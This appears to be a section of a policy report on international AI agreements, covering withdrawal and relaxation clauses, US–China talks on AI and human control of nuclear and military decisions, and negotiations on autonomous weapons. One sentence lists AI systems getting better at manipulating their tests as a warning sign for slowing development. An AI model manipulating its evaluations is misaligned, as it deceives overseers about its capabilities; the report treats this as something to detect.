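A government may also hesitate to join because it cannot tell how dangerous or valuable AI will be in five years. A clear way to withdraw would reduce this worry, much as President Clinton's promise about withdrawal helped win Senate approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Finke distinguishes leaving an agreement from relaxing it. Members might gradually raise a training limit as AI became safer, until it no longer restricted anyone. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone, and found that they mainly covered how one member could leave, and that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty.

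He weighs several ways of deciding when to relax a limit:

- **A fixed end date** is easy to verify, but companies that expect the limit to expire could spend the last months preparing for a race.
- **A council of experts** could judge whether AI had become safe, but a government might disagree and see the council as a threat to its sovereignty.
- **No stated condition** would leave the decision to all the members together, so the limit might outlast the danger.

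Finke recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest disagreement until after states have joined, which would make joining easier. But a government would be agreeing to a process whose result it could not predict, so it might still prefer to stay out.

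He suggests requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. He reasons that a non-member might suddenly buy enough chips to match the leaders, and members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had shorter notice periods.

Four months protects a member against an outsider that still has to build data centres, but does little against another member that already has them. With 100,000 chips, a departing member could exceed the MIRI limit within hours of the notice expiring, and probably sooner if it ignored the notice. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, with chips handed over or disabled. This would reassure the members that stay, but make joining riskier for a state that might want to leave. The secure processors could ease this conflict by keeping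 a departing member's chips locked until the notice period ended.

Wagman proposes delaying the restraint instead. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. A state could join without giving up anything immediately, and the two sides would not have to agree on how fast AI should progress in normal times.

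Most of these signs would appear first inside private laboratories, so the United States and China would still need inspections. Each would also have a reason to deny that its own systems had reached the agreed point. The leading country would probably reach that point first, so it might see the plan as slowing it down while its rival caught up. Wagman accepts that verification can never be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that countries are better off complying.

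### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and made a few statements about human control. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese government's summary echoed the American one.

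Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit on 24 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, probably at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

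At that meeting, on 19 November, the leaders discussed AI again. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement about humans and military decisions. The accounts of the two governments support some of these points better than others:

| Date | What they agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | American and Chinese summaries |
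| September 2026 | The two countries will continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | American and Chinese summaries |
| September 2026 | They will set up a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | They will cooperate more on AI | Chinese summary |
| November 2026 | AI should not take major military action on its own | Bessent's account |

Global Times reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific. Describing the pledge, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans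 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Nothing in this record limits how either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the military pledge had nothing to do with that competition, according to AsiaOne. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make rivals less likely to misread each other. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such measures require little, so rivals can agree on them fairly easily but can also drop them easily. Russia, for example, stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023.

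Researchers disagree about whether talks like these should become a bargain. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts in which neither side trades concessions. Limits on AI might come later, once the two countries had built some trust, and they would discuss export controls separately. Keeping export controls separate would protect the talks from disputes over chips, but also prevent the United States from offering chips in return for restraint. If RAND is right that penalties become less effective as AGI approaches, there may not be enough time for this gradual approach.

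Trump's own position is unclear. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that he promised in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. But he also said he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he thought both leaders wanted regulations. One explanation is that he would accept a deal with China but not rules written by a larger group of countries.

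The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome for Trump as an attempt to stop further American chip controls. If so, China may be keeping the AI talks going partly to avoid those controls, and its willingness to accept limits on its own developers remains untested.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up much of their time because their countries' truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

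Russia's position matters too, if only because of its armed forces. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

### Military AI declarations and autonomous weapons

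Wider groups of states have issued declarations on military AI, none of them binding. The United States and China have moved further from these over time:

| Declaration | Who supported it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Almost 60 states by late 2024 | China and Russia |
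| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The Hague text mostly asked states to use military AI responsibly. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it, yet accepted very similar words in its summary of the meeting with Biden two months later. China may have objected more to adopting the idea in a forum organised by American allies than to the idea itself.

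Talks on a binding agreement have focused on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether they should be binding.

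The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November after overnight talks. The members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the experts' new mandate.

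UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

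China's position is less clear than the American or Russian one. It has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few of the weapons armed forces are likely to want. For example, the ban would cover a weapon only if it could not be switched off once it had started.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block it. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Most states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they needed landmines again and withdrew from the landmine treaty.
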